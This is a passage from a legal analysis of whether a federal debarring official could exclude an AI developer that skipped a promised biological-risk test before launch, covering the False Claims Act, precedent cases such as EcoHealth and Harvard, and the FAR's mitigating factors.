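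The first version of the example probably involves no false claim. The developer bills the health agency for access to its models, and the agency gets that access. The bills include no statements about testing.

A bill can be false because of what it leaves out. The Supreme Court accepted this theory in *Universal Health Services v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016), a case about a mental health clinic that billed the government for specific kinds of therapy without disclosing that its staff lacked the required qualifications. The omission made the bills misleading half-truths. Under the Court's ruling, the theory applies only if the company violated a legal or contractual requirement that was material to the government's decision to pay.

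If the health agency's contract required the developer to follow its own framework, a bill for the untested model would come much closer to being a false claim. The agency or a whistleblower would still have to show that the bill contained a specific statement about the model, and that this statement was a half-truth because the test was missing. A bill for "access to models under the contract" might not be specific enough.

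Materiality could be just as hard to prove. The Court called the standard "demanding" and said that the government's right to refuse payment isn't enough to meet it. If an agency keeps paying after it learns of a violation, that is strong evidence that the violation was not material. A developer would look for other agencies that kept buying a model after news of a missed safety commitment. The government would have better evidence if it had rejected a rival's model because of a missing test.

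Ambiguity in a framework helps a developer less here than in an argument about willful breach of contract. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court held that liability depends on what a company actually believed when it submitted its claims. If the company thought at the time that it was breaking the rule, a plausible reading that its lawyer comes up with later does not protect it from liability. Internal messages showing that OpenAI's staff read its cybersecurity safeguard the way The Midas Project did would be damaging in a case like this, though no such messages are publicly known.

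The developer could lie more directly in its offer for the Army contract. Suppose that a month after the launch, its sales team writes in the offer, "We test every model for biological weapons risk before release." This is a false statement about the past. If it helps the developer win the contract, the government can argue that the lie tainted every later bill, even if the models work well.

Such a misstatement can also be a crime if the person responsible knew it was false. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), a painting contractor won work on Philadelphia transportation projects by falsely promising to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business. The Supreme Court upheld fraud convictions even though prosecutors had not tried to prove that the government lost money. A similar conviction over the Army offer would satisfy paragraph (a)(1), which covers fraud in obtaining a public contract.

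But the sales team didn't know about the skipped test, and the chief executive may never have read the offer. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), the D.C. Circuit refused to let the government prove knowledge by combining what different employees innocently knew. The government would need evidence that the chief executive saw the statement, or that the developer was reckless in letting the sales team make safety claims without checking them. The recklessness argument is fairly good if nobody at the company was responsible for checking.

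### What happened after cybersecurity settlements

Cybersecurity cases provide the best evidence of how the government treats false claims about testing. In 2021 the Justice Department started an initiative to use the False Claims Act against contractors that misrepresented their security. The table shows some of the settlements since then.

| Company | Year | Amount | Allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
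| Aerojet Rocketdyne | 2022 | $9 million | Misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity rules in defense and NASA contracts |
| Guidehouse and Nan McKay | 2024 | $11.3 million in total | Did not complete required security tests before launching a website for rent assistance |
| MORSECORP | 2025 | $4.6 million | Reported a security score of 104 out of 110 and did not promptly correct it after a consultant found a score of -142 |
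| Raytheon and Nightwing | 2025 | $8.4 million | Used a noncompliant internal system for work on defense contracts |
| Illumina | 2025 | $9.8 million | Sold gene sequencing systems with security flaws while claiming that the software met security standards |

The Guidehouse case is closest to the running example because both involve a skipped test before a launch. New York took the website down about 12 hours after it opened because some applicants' personal information had become visible online. The companies acknowledged that they had not completed the testing. But their contracts required it, unlike the developer's contract with the health agency.

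The Justice Department contended that Illumina's claims were false whether or not anyone had exploited the flaws. It could make the same argument about an AI developer's claims, even if the developer's model had never helped anyone build a weapon.

None of these settlements is publicly known to have led to a suspension or debarment. The Justice Department usually reserves agencies' right to exclude a company when it settles such a case, so the settlements did not prevent exclusion. The agencies most likely thought the payments and the companies' corrections protected them enough. A developer could cite this record to argue that debarment over a single skipped test would be unusually harsh.

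Many of these cases also settle without a trial, so they may not leave a civil judgment for an official to use.

### Failing to disclose a false claim

The disclosure cause in paragraph (b)(1)(vi) lets an official debar a contractor without a court judgment if one of its principals knowingly fails to disclose, in time, credible evidence that the company violated the False Claims Act in connection with a government contract. The duty to disclose also covers credible evidence of fraud, certain other federal crimes and significant overpayments. It lasts until three years after the final payment on the contract.

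A principal is an officer, director, owner, partner or someone else with primary management responsibility. The chief executive qualifies, and the head of safety testing might too, since the FAR's examples include the head of a division.

Suppose the Army awards the contract, and six months later the chief executive reads the winning offer, realizes that the sentence about testing is false and helped win the contract, and decides to say nothing. An official could then debar the developer for that silence. The official would have to prove by a preponderance of the evidence that the chief executive knew of credible evidence of a violation, but would not have to wait for a False Claims Act suit.

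The developer would have some time to investigate before reporting. When the agencies adopted this cause in 2008, they explained that "credible evidence" allows a company to make a preliminary examination first. If the developer's lawyers investigated and reasonably concluded that the false sentence had not influenced the Army, the developer might have no credible evidence of a violation to disclose. An official would view the developer's silence much less favorably if the chief executive had never asked a lawyer.

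In the first version of the running example, the chief executive knows only about a broken promise to the public, so this rule does not require the developer to report anything.

Disclosure can also reduce what a company pays. Verizon told the government about shortcomings in its secure internet service for agencies and cooperated with the investigation. The Justice Department gave Verizon credit for coming forward when they settled for $4.1 million in 2023.

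### Outcomes that would satisfy paragraph (a)

The table shows which results of a case about the developer's statements an official could use under paragraph (a).

| Outcome | Could an official use paragraph (a)? |
|---|---|
| Conviction for lying to win or keep a federal contract | Yes, under (a)(1) or (a)(3) |
| Conviction for another false statement to a federal agency | Yes, under (a)(3) |
| Court judgment or final agency determination for a false claim | Yes, probably under (a)(1) or (a)(3) |
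| Court judgment that the developer knowingly lied to the public | Yes, under (a)(3) |
| Court judgment that the developer misled the public without meaning to | Perhaps under (a)(3), otherwise only if it fits (a)(5) |
| Court judgment for public nuisance alone | Only if it fits (a)(5) |
| FTC consent order without a court case | No |
| Settlement before anyone sues | No |
| Letter from attorneys general, or a lawsuit still in progress | No |

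An unintentionally misleading statement is the hardest case. Paragraph (a)(3) refers to "making false statements" without mentioning intent or limiting the phrase to statements to the government. An official could say that this plainly includes a judgment for misleading the public. The developer could reply that the offenses listed around it, such as theft, forgery and bribery, are all deliberate, so the FAR's phrase covers only lying. The developer's reading is better, because carelessly overstating test results may deserve a penalty but is not the same kind of act as forging a test report.

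An official who accepts that reading can still try to use paragraph (a)(5), but would have to meet its conditions on integrity and present responsibility, which paragraph (a)(3) does not contain.

An official could also suspend a company for making false statements, and would need only adequate evidence to do so. California's complaint is probably not enough, because it contains allegations that OpenAI disputes. Documents showing that an executive approved a statement known to be false could be enough.

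In the running example, the chief executive's answer to the reporter would therefore make debarment much easier to justify than the skipped test would. If California sued and a judge found that the chief executive knew the answer was false, the official could rely on paragraph (a)(3) and would not have to argue that breaching a framework is an "offense".

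## Whether the catch-all cause reaches a broken promise

If the developer in the running example never lies about the skipped test, and no contract term or court judgment covers it, a debarring official can use only the catch-all cause in FAR 9.406-2(c). Its wording is broad enough to include a broken promise. In 2025 an official used the matching clause in the grant rules to debar a research group that had broken a safety commitment it had volunteered, but that commitment had become a term of a federal grant. No agency is publicly known to have excluded a company solely for breaking the company's own policy.

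### What the wording requires

Under *9.406-2 Causes for debarment*, the official needs a cause of "so serious or compelling a nature" that it affects the company's present responsibility.

"Cause" is a broader word than those used elsewhere in the list. Paragraph (a)(5) requires an "offense" and the contract cause requires a "violation", but a cause could be almost anything, including conduct that breaks no law. The catch-all also requires only that the cause "affects" present responsibility, whereas an offense under (a)(5) must affect it "seriously and directly".

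The official must still show that the conduct is serious or compelling. The FAR gives only "scant guidance" on responsibility, as Warnock (2021) complained in *Principled or Practical Responsibility*. A useful test comes from a bid-rigging case, in which a judge at HUD, the federal housing department, asked whether there was a current risk that doing business with the company would injure the government. Past acts are evidence of that risk. For the developer, the question would be what might go wrong for an agency that keeps buying its models.

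The catch-all for suspension, FAR 9.407-2(c), has almost the same wording. The chief executive's emails would easily meet its lower standard of proof. But the need for immediate protection would be hard to show if the health agency could stop using the new model, and easier to show if the Army were about to award its contract.

The grant rules have their own catch-all cause in 2 CFR 180.800(d), and its wording differs only slightly from the FAR's. Decisions under it are good evidence of what the FAR's catch-all might cover. To use the grant rules against the developer, an official would have to show that it takes part in federal grants or similar assistance, or could reasonably be expected to.

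### How agencies have used the catch-all

The best-documented cases involve scientists who falsified research. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) Departmental Appeals Board's *Dr. Paul F. Langlois, DAB No. 1409* (1993) describes a case in which an HHS official decided that fabricating data was a "serious and compelling" cause that affected a researcher's present responsibility. Two later cases reached the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Its *Memorandum Opinion* (2011) decided *Brodie v. HHS*, and Retraction Watch's *Court tosses out researcher’s bid to overturn funding ban* covers its 2025 decision in *Frech v. HHS*. The Departmental Appeals Board's *Office of Research Integrity, DAB CR6690* (2025) concerns Ariel Fernández, a chemist formerly at Rice University.

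HHS has also used the catch-all against institutions. Its *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025) explains why HHS debarred EcoHealth Alliance, a US nonprofit that studied emerging viruses, and describes HHS's earlier action against the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China.

| Case | Conduct the agency found | Link to federal business | Basis or standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langlois (1993) | Fabricated research data | Research fellowship at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) | "Serious and compelling" cause affecting present responsibility | HHS proposed debarment and Langlois appealed |
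| *Brodie* (2011) | 15 instances of false images in papers, presentations and grant applications | Sought research grants | Preponderance of the evidence, then deferential court review | Court upheld seven years |
| *Frech* (2025) | Falsified or fabricated images, at least recklessly | NIH funded the work | Deferential court review | Court upheld three years |
| Fernández (2025) | Falsified results in papers, manuscripts and grant applications | Sought research grants | Undisputed facts, without a hearing | Judge recommended 15 years |
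| Wuhan Institute of Virology (2023) | Did not supply laboratory records | Worked under EcoHealth's NIH grant | Grant catch-all, uncontested | Ten years |
| EcoHealth Alliance (2025) | Late reporting, missing records and misleading explanations | Held NIH grants | Grant catch-all | Five years |

None of the scientists had to be convicted or lose a civil case before being debarred. Paragraph (a)(3) of the FAR's list already covers "falsification or destruction of records", but only after a conviction or civil judgment. HHS evidently thought the catch-all cause could apply to a listed offense even without a judgment.

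The two court decisions support a broad catch-all less than they first appear to. Scott Brodie, a pathologist, argued that HHS had applied too low a standard of intent, that the evidence was disputed, and that the department had ignored whether he could be trusted now. The court rejected all three arguments. It called present responsibility the "central issue" in any debarment and found that the department's judge had addressed it by writing that Brodie "is manifestly untrustworthy" to handle federal funds. But Brodie did not argue that faking images was outside the permitted causes, and the court never interpreted the catch-all.

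In *Frech*, the judge mostly decided how much explanation a debarring official owes. Ivana Frech had worked at the University of Utah, and HHS debarred her in 2023, about a decade after its investigation began. Early in the case, the court said that HHS might have "more explaining to do", partly because it had not addressed her argument about how much time had passed. HHS reconsidered, gave fuller reasons and reached the same result. The judge then upheld the debarment, though he made clear that he might have decided differently. In another case, the same court vacated a researcher's debarment because HHS had refused him a hearing on facts that were genuinely in dispute.

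An official who gave careful reasons for debarring the developer could therefore expect a court to defer to them on the facts. It is harder to say whether the developer's conduct resembles what these scientists did. They gave false information about research that the government was paying for or had been asked to pay for. The developer has so far told no lies, and nobody at the health agency asked about its tests. The scientists had also broken a federal regulation that defined research misconduct, but no federal regulation defines misconduct under an AI safety framework, which raises a problem of fair notice.

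### EcoHealth's promise to stop

EcoHealth's case is much closer to the running example because it began with a safety commitment that the organization wrote itself.

An NIH institute was funding EcoHealth to study bat coronaviruses, partly through laboratory work in Wuhan. In May 2016 the institute asked whether the work fell under a federal pause on funding experiments that could make certain viruses more dangerous. EcoHealth replied that its modified viruses were very unlikely to be a threat. It also promised that if any of them grew faster than a stated benchmark, it would stop the experiments and tell the institute immediately.

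The institute let the work go ahead. It set the limit at growth more than ten times (one log) that of the parent strain, and wrote it into the grant terms that November. From 2018, those terms required EcoHealth to notify the institute immediately if a virus exceeded the limit, and further research on that virus might need a federal review.

EcoHealth filed its report on the grant's fifth year in August 2021, nearly two years late. The report described an experiment that seemed to have crossed the limit, and the institute had received no notice of it. EcoHealth said it had already described the same experiment in the previous year's report. NIH experts thought the two reports probably described different experiments and asked for the original laboratory notebooks, which were in Wuhan. EcoHealth forwarded the request, but NIH never received the notebooks. EcoHealth blamed the late report on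 being locked out of NIH's computer system, but the system's logs showed no lockout.

In January 2025 the HHS debarring official excluded EcoHealth for five years after finding that it lacked "business integrity and business honesty". The official relied on the catch-all alone, even though the grant rules have a separate cause for seriously violating a public agreement. An official can evidently treat a safety lapse as serious enough for the catch-all without a court ruling or a showing that anyone was hurt.

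However, EcoHealth did much more than break a promise. By the time of the experiment, the limit was a binding grant term, and HHS also gave a lot of weight to the missing records and misleading explanations. The decision doesn't separate these failings, so it doesn't show whether the official would have debarred EcoHealth for the late notification alone. No court has published a ruling on the debarment.

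Even if the institute had never written the limit into the grant, EcoHealth's letter would still have been a promise made directly to an agency, which considered it when deciding whether to let the research continue. The developer in the running example made its promise to the public. Its position would be similar if, for example, the health agency asked about biological risk, the developer sent its framework in reply, and the agency dropped its plans to test the model itself. An official could then say that the agency had accepted a risk because of the developer's promise.

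### Has anyone been excluded for breaking their own policy?

There is no publicly known exclusion based only on a company's breach of its own policy. Agencies don't publish the reasons for many of their decisions, and they settle some cases by agreement, so an obscure example may exist. But companies have long broken their own codes of conduct, and if officials regularly treated that as enough to exclude them, there would probably be a well-known case by now.

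When a company breaks its own rules, an official can usually cite something worse. In 2003 GSA proposed to debar the telephone company MCI, formerly WorldCom, saying that it lacked the necessary internal controls and business ethics. The company had ignored its own standards, but it had also committed an accounting fraud of about $11 billion. In 2012 the Environmental Protection Agency suspended BP over its conduct in the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. BP's safety failures were central to that case, but the company had already agreed to plead guilty to crimes that included manslaughter.

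The MCI case helps an official in one way, because GSA treated a fraud mainly against investors as a reason to doubt the company as a supplier. So the developer couldn't defend itself just by saying it made its promise to the public, not the government.

### The National Academies and the climate chapter

Two current disputes test how broadly the government can use exclusion. One concerns the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private institution that advises the government on science. In December 2025 the Academies and the Federal Judicial Center, the research and education arm of the federal courts, published a manual on scientific evidence for judges. Republican state attorneys general complained that its chapter on climate science favored the cities and counties suing oil companies. The judicial center removed the chapter from its version, but the Academies kept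 it on their website.

In a March letter from the Montana Department of Justice (2026), state attorneys general asked the Transportation, Defense and Energy departments to investigate whether to suspend or debar the Academies. They cited the FAR's catch-all cause for suspension and the grant rules' catch-all cause for debarment. The letter makes several kinds of complaint, and each has to be considered separately to see whether any resembles breaking a safety framework.

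| Complaint | Where the duty comes from | Comparable version of the running example |
|---|---|---|
| People involved in the chapter had undisclosed ties to climate litigation | Terms of an $875,000 National Science Foundation grant | The contract requires the test |
| The reviewers did not include dissenters | The same grant's conditions on peer review | The contract requires the test |
| The chapter was biased | A federal statute, read together with the Academies' own stated value of objectivity | A state law requires the developer to follow its framework |
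| The Academies did not provide the impartial analysis they promise | Public commitments | The developer breaks a promise on its website |

The attorneys general put the first three complaints in the part of the letter that argues for suspension or debarment. They made their argument about the public commitments mainly in a separate part, which asks Congress to investigate before it allocates funding. Congress can refuse to fund an institution for almost any reason, so a broken public commitment is a good argument there. The attorneys general did not present broken commitments as a separate cause for suspension or debarment, even though they were trying hard to get the Academies excluded.

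They came closest with the complaint about bias. The statute they cite requires the Academies to report on "any subject of science", but they take the duty to be objective from the Academies' own description of their values. If that argument worked, an official could read an organization's own promises into a broad legal duty and debar the organization for breaking them. The argument seems weak, because a statute that requires an institution to write reports doesn't obviously make everything on its website legally binding. SB 53 is different because it expressly requires large developers to follow their frameworks.

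The letter also suggests that the chapter's alleged misstatements might be research misconduct, citing *Brodie* and *Frech*, but those cases are a poor fit. Brodie published images altered so much that they no longer showed what he said they did. The attorneys general mostly allege that the chapter overstates how firmly science can link particular damage to human-caused warming. The misconduct rule that applied to Brodie excluded "honest differences in interpretations or judgments of data", and the dispute over the chapter looks much more like such a difference.

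In a social media post on 19 July 2026, President Trump also ordered officials to consider suspending or debarring the Academies and called their work "fraudulent, biased, and misleading", according to *Trump Proposes Defunding National Academies* (Zhang, 2026). Bias is not a listed cause for debarment, and fraud counts only with a conviction or civil judgment. There is none against the Academies, so an official would have to rely on the grant terms or the catch-all cause.

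In Legal Planet's *Escalating the War on Science*, the law professor Dan Farber argued that none of the usual causes was present and that the real objection was ideological. Farber includes the catch-all among these causes but doesn't explain why it fails. Presumably it fails because publishing a disputed account of climate science is not serious misconduct. That seems right for the complaint about bias, but the complaint about conflicts of interest needs a factual answer. Pielke (2026), in *"Behind the Scenes" at the National Academies*, says that the chapter's sections on extreme weather copied more than 40% of their text from an article whose lead author is a lawyer at a firm that represents climate plaintiffs. The chapter did acknowledge adapting and excerpting that article, which makes an accusation of concealment harder to sustain.

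In August the Academies took the chapter down and announced an independent review of how they had produced it. Clark (2026) reported in *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process* that the review should finish by the fall and would not examine the validity of climate science. At the end of September, Federal News Network's *A dispute involving the National Academies continues to test the suspension* (2026) described the matter as still open. No agency is publicly known to have suspended the Academies or formally proposed to debar them.

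The Academies' retreat shows that a threat of exclusion can work without a valid cause. About 70% of their funding comes from federal grants and contracts, according to Legal Planet. An AI developer with large government contracts might also change its behavior long before a court could decide whether the catch-all covered its conduct. That possibility raises the separate question of retaliation.

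### The referral of Harvard

The government's case against Harvard depends on a legal duty under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids discrimination on grounds such as race and national origin in programs that receive federal money. In 2025 the civil rights office at HHS found that Harvard had shown deliberate indifference to harassment of Jewish and Israeli students. In September it referred the university to the department's debarment officials, alongside a civil rights proceeding. HHS described debarment as a tool to protect the integrity of federally supported programs.

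Fierce Biotech's *HHS division refers Harvard for potential debarment* noted that the referral came soon after Harvard won a court ruling against the administration's freeze on its research funding. Axios' *HHS seeks to ban Harvard from federal funding in civil rights case* (2025) reported that the university could lose hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

The publicly stated ground in Harvard's case is a violation of federal law that recipients of federal money have to agree to follow. A critic could easily accuse Harvard of breaking its own policies against harassment as well, but that is not the stated ground. If an official debarred Harvard for violating federal law, the decision would be a precedent for using exclusion to enforce a statute. It would offer little guidance on a promise that no statute or agreement made binding.

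Using the catch-all here is still a stretch. The law firm Dorsey & Whitney says agencies have traditionally debarred grant recipients only for the most egregious conduct, such as fraud. Title VI also has its own procedure for cutting off funds, which requires a hearing and a report to Congress and limits the cutoff to the program where the discrimination happened. Debarment would cover every program. Harvard could argue that an official can't use a general clause to avoid the limits Congress set in a specific one.

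A developer could try the same argument about SB 53, which sets a maximum fine of $1 million for breaching a framework. The argument would be less persuasive there, because California's choice of penalty doesn't limit what a federal agency may do to protect itself.

Harvard and the administration held settlement talks, but the outcome was uncertain as of February 2026. The debarment effort was still under way in July, and no decision to debar the university is publicly known.

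### The argument for debarring the developer

An official who wanted to use the catch-all in the initial version of the running example could argue as follows:

1. The developer knowingly broke its promise to test the model for biological weapons risk.
2. The breach was serious.
3. It shows that the developer's word on safety is unreliable.
4. Federal agencies rely on that word when they buy and use its models.

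If all four premises are true, agencies that keep buying from the developer are exposed to risks they can't see, which is a good reason to doubt its present responsibility. The argument is sensible, but some of its premises are weaker than others.

**The breach is proven.** The promise had no exceptions, and the chief executive's email shows that the developer skipped the test on purpose. That easily meets the preponderance standard. Even without the email, an official could ask for the test results and infer that the developer skipped the test if it had none. NIH reasoned similarly when it could not get the Wuhan notebooks. A breach would be much harder to prove in a dispute over wording, like the one about GPT-5.3-Codex.

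**The breach was serious.** The developer skipped a test for a risk that could kill a great many people, and did so to beat a rival. It would answer that nobody was harmed and that the model may be safe. That is only a partial answer, because the test was meant to find out whether the model was safe.

A better answer is that a rival that never promised a biological test could release an equally capable model without one and create the same danger. If the danger makes the conduct serious, the official should be willing to debar the rival too, and the promise hardly matters. An official who relies on the broken promise instead needs to explain why breaking it is worse than, say, a company's failure to meet its published target for cutting carbon emissions.

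The official could reply that the two things matter together. The rival's customers know they have no assurance about biological risk and can ask for one, while the developer's customers think they already have one. This reply is fairly good, but it makes the seriousness of the breach depend on whether customers relied on the promise.

The contract cause covers only serious violations, and it would be odd if an official could debar a company more easily for breaking a promise that no agency had bargained for than for breaking a contract. Skipping the test might not be serious enough even if a contract clause required it, so it is less likely to be serious enough without one.

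**The developer's word is unreliable.** One broken promise is some evidence that a company will break others. The evidence is stronger here because the chief executive's reason for skipping the test, a rival's upcoming launch, nearly always applies in this industry.

But officials have usually had much more than one breach to support a debarment. Brodie's case involved 15 instances of false images, and EcoHealth gave NIH doubtful explanations for years. The developer might also have an excellent record of keeping its contracts. Many companies treat a contract as binding and a published policy as closer to a plan. An official may reasonably dislike that attitude, but it doesn't mean the developer will cheat the health agency.

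The developer's public statements matter more than the skipped test. Suppose the developer had written in its release report, "We did not complete our planned biological test before launch." It would still have broken its promise, but an agency could have read the report and decided whether to wait. It would be hard to call the developer's word unreliable when it had disclosed the problem voluntarily. In the running example, the report didn't mention the test and the promise stayed on the website. This gives an official some reason to worry about what else the developer leaves out, even though it isn't a lie.

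The premise that **agencies rely on the promise** is the weakest on the initial facts. The health agency's contract doesn't mention the framework, and nothing suggests that anyone at the agency had read it. The agency uses the model for its own work, and its staff are unlikely to build a weapon. If the untested model helps someone else build one, the victims will be members of the public, who have no contract with the developer.

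The official could argue that the government's interests include public health. HHS took that view when it referred to the potential health consequences of EcoHealth's conduct. But the government was paying for the EcoHealth experiments, so it had a direct interest in their safety. The developer would have released its model to the public even if no agency bought it.

An official could also argue that agencies have to trust developers about testing in general, because few agencies can test a model for biological risk themselves. This argument has some merit, since the health agency relies on the same staff and executives for information about security flaws, errors and changes to the model. However, agencies depend less on a developer's word if they use their right under GSA's AI clause to test models.

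Reliance would be much easier to prove with documents, such as a security review at the health agency that cited the framework, or an email exchange in which a contracting officer asked about biological testing and received a link to the framework. The agency's behavior after it learned of the breach would matter too. In *Lion Raisins v. United States* (2001), the Court of Federal Claims rejected the Agriculture Department's decision to suspend a raisin supplier over falsified inspection certificates. The department had known about the problem and kept awarding the company contracts, each time finding it responsible. If the health agency extended the developer's contract after reading the emails, the developer would cite that case.

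### Does "any other cause" mean any cause?

Even if an official proved all four premises, the developer could object that the catch-all covers only conduct like the listed causes. The developer made a similar argument about "any other offense" in paragraph (a)(5), and *Fischer v. United States* (2024) is good authority for it. In that case, the Supreme Court read a broad ban on obstructing official proceedings as limited by the narrower ban on evidence tampering just before it.

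The official would rely on the words "any other cause". In *Harrison v. PPG Industries* (1980), the Supreme Court interpreted a statute that listed certain decisions by the Environmental Protection Agency and then added "any other final action". The Court held that the phrase was not limited to actions like those listed. It took a similar view of "any other law enforcement officer" in *Ali v. Federal Bureau of Prisons* (2008), partly because the items before the phrase had no obvious common feature that would limit it.

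The FAR's causes, such as bribery, unpaid taxes and failure to keep a drug-free workplace, have little in common as types of conduct, so it is hard to say what "similar" would mean. The Congressional Research Service's *Procurement Debarment and Suspension of Government Contractors* likewise treats "other causes" that affect responsibility as separate from the specified offenses.

But in almost all of the listed causes, the company has broken a law, a contract or some other binding duty, and a purely voluntary promise is none of these. If the catch-all in paragraph (c) reached such promises, it is hard to see why the drafters required a judgment in paragraph (a) or a contract term in paragraph (b), since an official could always avoid those limits by using paragraph (c).

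The research cases partly answer that last point. HHS debarred scientists for falsification without first getting a judgment, and the court upheld the debarments in *Brodie* and *Frech*. So the catch-all can cover conduct that closely resembles a listed offense, even without the judgment that paragraph (a) would require. This weakens the position of the developer in the running example, whose revenue is high enough for SB 53 to make the framework binding. An official could try to prove the SB 53 violation directly, without waiting for California to sue, and argue under the catch-all that the developer knowingly broke the law. The developer could no longer claim that it broke only a voluntary promise, but it could still dispute whether the violation was serious enough.

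A smaller developer, with revenue of $400 million, would have a stronger objection because its framework would be entirely voluntary. An official would have to claim that breaking a lawful, unenforceable promise was as serious as the misconduct on the list. The wording of the catch-all doesn't rule out that claim. The sensible reading is that the catch-all has no fixed categories, but the listed causes indicate how serious the conduct must be.

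On that reading, debarring either developer on the initial facts would probably be a mistake, and a court could well overturn the debarment. The official would have good evidence of a deliberate breach, but little evidence that the developer had deceived an agency or that any agency had relied on the promise. The case for debarment would be much stronger if the health agency had asked about the test and the developer had sent it the framework without mentioning that the test never happened.

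It is uncertain how much a court would defer to an official who disagreed. In *Brodie*, the court accepted HHS's interpretation of its misconduct rule because it was reasonable. The Supreme Court has since narrowed that kind of deference in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019). A judge must first try to work out what a regulation means, and should defer only if the regulation is genuinely ambiguous and the interpretation is the agency's official position. One debarring official's view of "any other cause" might not qualify, especially since the official works for a single agency and the FAR applies to the whole government.

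## How an official would decide once a cause exists

An official who finds a cause for debarment may still decide not to debar, and must consider how serious the conduct was and what the company has done since. A developer that has plainly broken its framework will therefore usually do better by showing how it has fixed the problem than by disputing the breach.

### From referral to pre-notice letter

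Debarring officials mostly rely on others to bring them cases. According to the Interagency Suspension and Debarment Committee's *Section 873 Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2023, referrals come from contracting officials, law enforcement and members of the public who can substantiate a complaint. Some companies report themselves. Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside agencies, also refer cases. The *Annual Report to the President and Congress* from their joint council, CIGIE, lists 3,804 suspensions or debarments among the results of their work in fiscal year 2025.

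In the running example, the head of safety testing could send the chief executive's emails to the health agency's inspector general, who could refer the case to the debarring official. An outside group like the Midas Project could complain too, but without the emails it would struggle to show that the test never happened.

The official can decline a referral or put it on hold. Agencies received 2,018 referrals in fiscal year 2023 and declined only 56, though the committee doesn't count a case on hold as declined.

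The official may then send a pre-notice letter describing the alleged misconduct and asking the company to respond. The letter does not exclude the company from contracts. In a letter to the developer, the official might ask whether it ever ran the biological test, who approved the release, and whether it skipped tests for other models. Agencies sent 97 pre-notice letters in fiscal year 2023. Drawing on their experience as former debarring officials, Robbins and Nguyen (2025) write in *Suspension And Debarment* that the government now often talks to companies before issuing any notice, and that companies improve their ethics programs to avoid exclusion.

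A pre-notice letter would suit a framework breach well, because the official could learn the facts before deciding whether any cause really covers them.

### The notice and its immediate effect

If the official wants to go further, the next step is a notice of proposed debarment, which makes the company ineligible at once.

Most commenters on the January 2025 rule wanted to end this immediate effect, arguing that an official who sees an urgent risk can already suspend the company. The agencies kept it. They replied in the Federal Register that officials did not overuse it and could send a pre-notice letter instead. Under the grant rules, a company stays eligible until the official decides, unless the official suspends it. The agencies argued that contracts are more likely than grants to need immediate exclusion when something goes wrong. Sacilotto's *A Long Overdue Update*, a guide for contractors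 and their lawyers, calls it debatable whether the agencies' reasons justify treating the two differently.

The critics have a good point in a case like the developer's, where it is unclear whether a cause exists. The developer has 30 days to reply, and if there is no hearing, the official then normally has 45 days to decide. Even without extensions, the developer could be ineligible for about two and a half months.

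During that time the Army generally could not evaluate the developer's offer, and the health agency's contract might come up for renewal. If the official cleared the developer before the Army awarded the contract, the contracting officer could consider the offer but would not have to. The developer could therefore lose both customers even if it persuaded the official not to debar it.

### Who has to prove what

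Under *Subpart 9.4*, the developer's reply must identify specific facts that contradict the notice. A general denial is not enough to get a hearing. The reply must also list the developer's affiliates, any similar actions by other agencies, and any related criminal or civil cases that the notice left out. If the developer hides something or lies, the agency can take further action against it.

A hearing is only for settling disputed facts, and the emails leave little dispute about whether the chief executive knew about the skipped test. Whether skipping it was serious enough to justify debarment is a matter of judgment, so the official can decide that without witnesses.

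GSA's hearing rules, which FindLaw reproduces, allow cross-examination and hearsay, so the head of safety testing could testify about what a colleague said about the launch. But hearings are uncommon, according to Sacilotto, partly because many agencies have nobody to conduct them. Companies and officials usually handle cases through written submissions and meetings.

| Stage | Who has to show what | Can the developer win new contracts meanwhile? |
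|---|---|---|
| Referral | Whoever refers the case supplies documents | Yes |
| Pre-notice letter | Nobody has a formal burden | Yes |
| Suspension, if the official uses it | The agency needs adequate evidence of a cause and an immediate need for protection | No |
| Notice of proposed debarment | The agency states the conduct and the cause clearly enough for the developer to respond | No |
| Finding a cause | The agency needs a preponderance of the evidence, or a conviction or civil judgment | No |
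| Deciding whether to debar | The developer has to show that it is presently responsible and that debarment is unnecessary | No |

After a judgment, the agency does not have to prove the same facts again, because the developer has already had a chance to contest them in court or gave up that chance by settling. For example, the official can rely on a California court's finding that the developer skipped the test. But the official still has to decide whether the developer is presently responsible, because the court did not decide that.

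Once the agency has established a cause, the burden moves to the developer. It has to satisfy the same official who proposed the debarment.

### The factors in FAR 9.406-1(a)

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *9.406-1 General* lists 17 factors that an official should consider. Before January 2025 it listed ten and treated them as mitigating. The agencies then added factors 11 to 17 from the grant rules, and several of these can count against a company. No single factor necessarily decides the case.

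| Factor | What the official considers | The developer in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Effective standards and controls at the time, or before any government investigation | It had a written rule, but the chief executive overrode it by email |
| 2 | Prompt self-reporting to the right agency | It told no agency |
| 3 and 4 | A full internal investigation, and cooperation with the government | It can still do both |
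| 5 | Payment of any liability and government costs | It owes nothing unless a court or agency says so |
| 6 | Discipline of the people responsible | This would have to include the chief executive |
| 7 and 8 | Remedial measures, new controls and training | It can run the test and change how it approves releases |
| 9 | Enough time to fix the underlying problem | This depends on when the official acts |
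| 10 | Whether management understands how serious the misconduct was | This is doubtful if the chief executive still defends the decision |
| 11 | Any pattern of wrongdoing, and actual or potential harm | One skipped test and no known harm, but very large potential harm |
| 12 and 14 | Who carried out the wrongdoing, and whether the company's leaders tolerated it | The chief executive made the decision |
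| 13 | Whether the wrongdoing was pervasive | Probably not, if this was the only skipped test |
| 15 and 16 | Earlier exclusions or agreements over similar conduct | None |
| 17 | Anything else relevant | Agencies may be able to test the model themselves |

Self-reporting would probably help the developer most for the least effort. In the initial version of the example, the developer has no duty to tell the government about the skipped test, but an official would still give it credit for doing so. Calling the health agency the day after launch would be much stronger evidence that the developer takes its promises seriously than calling after a reporter has obtained the emails. Few companies come forward first. In fiscal year 2023, nine agencies told the Interagency Suspension and Debarment Committee about a total of 37 companies and individuals that had done so.

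To cooperate fully, the developer would have to hand over the emails and let the head of safety testing speak freely to investigators. Firing that person for reporting the breach would be one of the worst things it could do, because it would suggest that the company wants to hide problems and would probably break SB 53's rule against retaliation.

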